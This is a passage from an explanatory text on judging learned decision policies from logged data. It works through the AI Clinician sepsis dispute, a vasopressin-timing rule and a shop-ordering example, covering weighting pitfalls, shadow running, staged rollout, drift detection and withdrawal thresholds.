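Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, had already shown what can go wrong with such tests. They trained their own policy on 19,275 sepsis patients and evaluated it on 3,855 of them at a time. On average, only 25 patients had received every treatment the policy recommended. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

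A policy of never giving either treatment scored best under one of the weighted estimators. Only records of patients who received neither treatment count towards that score, and those patients were less ill to begin with. The shop would see the same effect if it tested a policy of never ordering, because the matching weeks are those when the shelves were already full. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) cites this problem as a reason to leave out off-policy evaluation.

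The fitted model in Gottesman and colleagues' test also gave too high an estimate for the learned policy. The estimate was around 70, while a ward with no deaths and normal lengths of stay would score about 50. The doctors' policy scored about 30.

They also examined the argument that a policy must be good if patients do best when doctors follow it. Plotting mortality against the gap between the given and recommended doses produced a U-shaped curve with its minimum at zero, but recommending random treatment or no treatment produced similar curves. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sickest. This weakens the AI Clinician's evidence about matching doses, though it doesn't show that the recommendations were wrong.

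The policies themselves were unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare?* also found that sepsis policies changed significantly with the input features, the time step, the reward and the random seed.

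In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued that the AI Clinician has the no-treatment problem. In most of their repetitions, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

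The reply answers the specific charge better than the general one. Whatever dose a policy favours, it can look good if the patients who match it are unusual. Comparing how ill the most heavily weighted patients were with how ill the whole group was would test this directly. Komorowski and colleagues also report that their patient model, simulated under the doctors' policy, predicted mortality of 22.47% against an actual 22.5%. Like a replay of the managers' own orders, this supports the model where doctors acted as usual but does not show what would happen under the new policy. The researchers agree that the system is nowhere near ready to direct treatment and needs prospective testing.

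### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors differ over when to add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, the rule either starts vasopressin or waits. They evaluated it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 other hospitals. For patients at the other hospitals, the rule differed from the doctors as follows (the last four rows are medians at the time vasopressin was started).

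| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The medians differ moderately, but the first row means at least 56% of patients would get a different treatment. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors started it, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended.

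Weighted importance sampling gave the rule an estimated reward 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. For the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the difference was 15, with an interval of −48 to 129, so the rule could have been harmful there. A separate analysis found lower odds of dying in hospital when the doctors' action matched the rule, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). That analysis compares decisions hour by hour, so a patient can count as matching in many hours without having followed the rule throughout. The result also depended on modelling choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included no effect. The result was also not significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward.

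Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, question the reward as well as the data. The reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so 20 reductions can cancel out a death. The odds ratio avoids this objection because it counts actual deaths, but the rule being tested was still learned from that reward. They also note that the records lacked important influences on survival, such as the choice of antibiotics. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of matching the rule and the chance of dying by 46% could explain the whole association. Murray and colleagues consider the simple rules used for comparison too weak, because those rules start vasopressin later than current guidance suggests.

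Other evidence is less encouraging. According to Murray and colleagues, pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-like drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, used a doubly robust method on two of the same databases and found no clear effect of adding vasopressin early. In the database that supplied most of the patients they analysed, they estimated 1.6 percentage points more deaths, with an interval from 7.8 fewer to 5.5 more. They had first excluded 620 of 3,035 patients because their treatment was too predictable for a fair comparison. The study examined the effect of adding vasopressin within three hours, not of following the learned rule, so it doesn't refute Kalimouttou and colleagues.

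A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes one that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the combined dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. The trial compares early with late treatment and does not test the learned rule itself, but it would give much stronger evidence about the rule's main recommendation than another analysis of old records would.

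### Shadow running and staged exposure

After the tests on records, the shop can run the policy in *shadow*. The policy receives live inputs and proposes orders, but the manager still places them. This exposes broken data feeds and absurd proposals at little risk. Disagreement with the manager is not in itself a fault, since even a perfect clone would match the manager's order in only 46% of weeks, and the λ = 1 policy would match it in about 32%. Asking the manager about the mismatches is useful because the manager may know something that the log doesn't record.

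Shadow running doesn't show how the policy's own orders would affect later stock. The owner can fill part of this gap by replaying the policy on fresh demand, using a second, calculated stock figure. Each week the program updates this figure with actual demand and the policy's proposed order, then uses it as the policy's next input.

The next step is *staged exposure*, in which the policy places real orders for a small part of the business. If the owner has ten branches, the policy runs only one of them, and a surge costs 50 thousand per branch, the loss is 50 thousand instead of 500 thousand. The other branches also provide a comparison under the same general conditions.

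If weekly profit in each branch varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 thousand, a live trial comparing one trial branch with one ordinary branch must run for about 92 weeks before the λ = 1 policy's gain of 0.59 equals two standard errors. The λ = 5 policy's gain of 0.08 would take about 5,000 weeks. Importance weighting would need only about 125 logged weeks for the λ = 5 policy, if profit depends on that week's order alone and the log is free of confounding. For a tightly constrained policy, the live trial is therefore mainly a check for unexpected harm, and the logged records give a better estimate of the gain.

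During the trial, the program should store each order and the probability it gave that order, so that the next evaluation won't have to estimate β for those weeks. The effective sample will also be larger if the running policy avoids giving tiny probabilities to orders that a later policy may favour, as *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* recommends for logged systems in general.

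### Drift and withdrawal

Once the policy is running, the owner has to notice when the inputs no longer resemble the log. One common measure is the *population stability index*, which sorts an input into bands and adds up

Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

where q is a band's share of the log and p its share of recent weeks. It equals the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. If low, normal and high demand made up 30%, 50% and 20% of the log but 20%, 40% and 40% of the last half-year, the index is 0.20. Analysts often treat 0.1 as a sign of some change and 0.25 as a sign of a large one. These thresholds suit large samples. With 26 independent weeks, three bands and ten years of earlier records, the index would exceed 0.1 about three times in ten even if nothing had changed.

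The owner should measure stock and demand separately. If stock drifts while demand is steady, the policy's own orders are probably responsible, and a tighter constraint may help. If demand drifts, the owner needs new records or a person's judgement. Neither measure detects a familiar input that now needs a different action, as when deliveries start taking three weeks. To catch this, the owner can compare each week's predicted stock with the stock that arrives.

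An average over half a year is also too slow to catch a sudden surge, so the program needs to check each week's input separately and hand the decision to the manager if the input fails the check. Together, these checks should cover inputs with no recorded action to copy, inputs that no action can bring back to normal, and recorded actions that have become wrong.

Thresholds for withdrawing the policy are best set before release, when nobody has a result to defend. A loss takes a long time to detect from total profit. If large orders earn nothing, the λ = 1 policy loses 0.32 thousand a week compared with the managers, or about 8 thousand in half a year, but the difference in profit between two branches would vary by about 14 thousand over the same period through luck alone.

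Testing the estimate on which the policy depends is quicker. The λ = 1 policy places its first five large orders in about 12 weeks, and the owner could withdraw it if those orders earn less than 1.5 thousand on average. If the profit from a large order has a standard deviation of 2 thousand, an owner following this rule would withdraw the policy about 5% of the time if the estimate of 3.0 thousand is right, and about 95% of the time if large orders earn nothing. At λ = 5, five large orders take about 36 weeks, but each week of waiting costs much less.

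Withdrawing the policy also requires a working alternative. The manager has to take over whatever stock the policy has built up, and may be out of practice after a year without placing orders.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

- The effective sample size over whole runs, the largest weights, and a description of the cases that carry them.
- The same evaluation applied to obviously bad policies, such as never ordering or never treating.
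- Importance-weighted, fitted and doubly robust estimates side by side, using more than one clone.
- An account from the original decision-makers of what they knew that the log leaves out.
- The results after retraining with other random seeds, time steps and reward weights.
- A comparison with a simple rule that a competent person would accept.
- For a replay, evidence that it reproduces recorded stock, and its results on invented surges.
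- Withdrawal thresholds dated before release, their false-alarm rates, and the name of the person who takes over.
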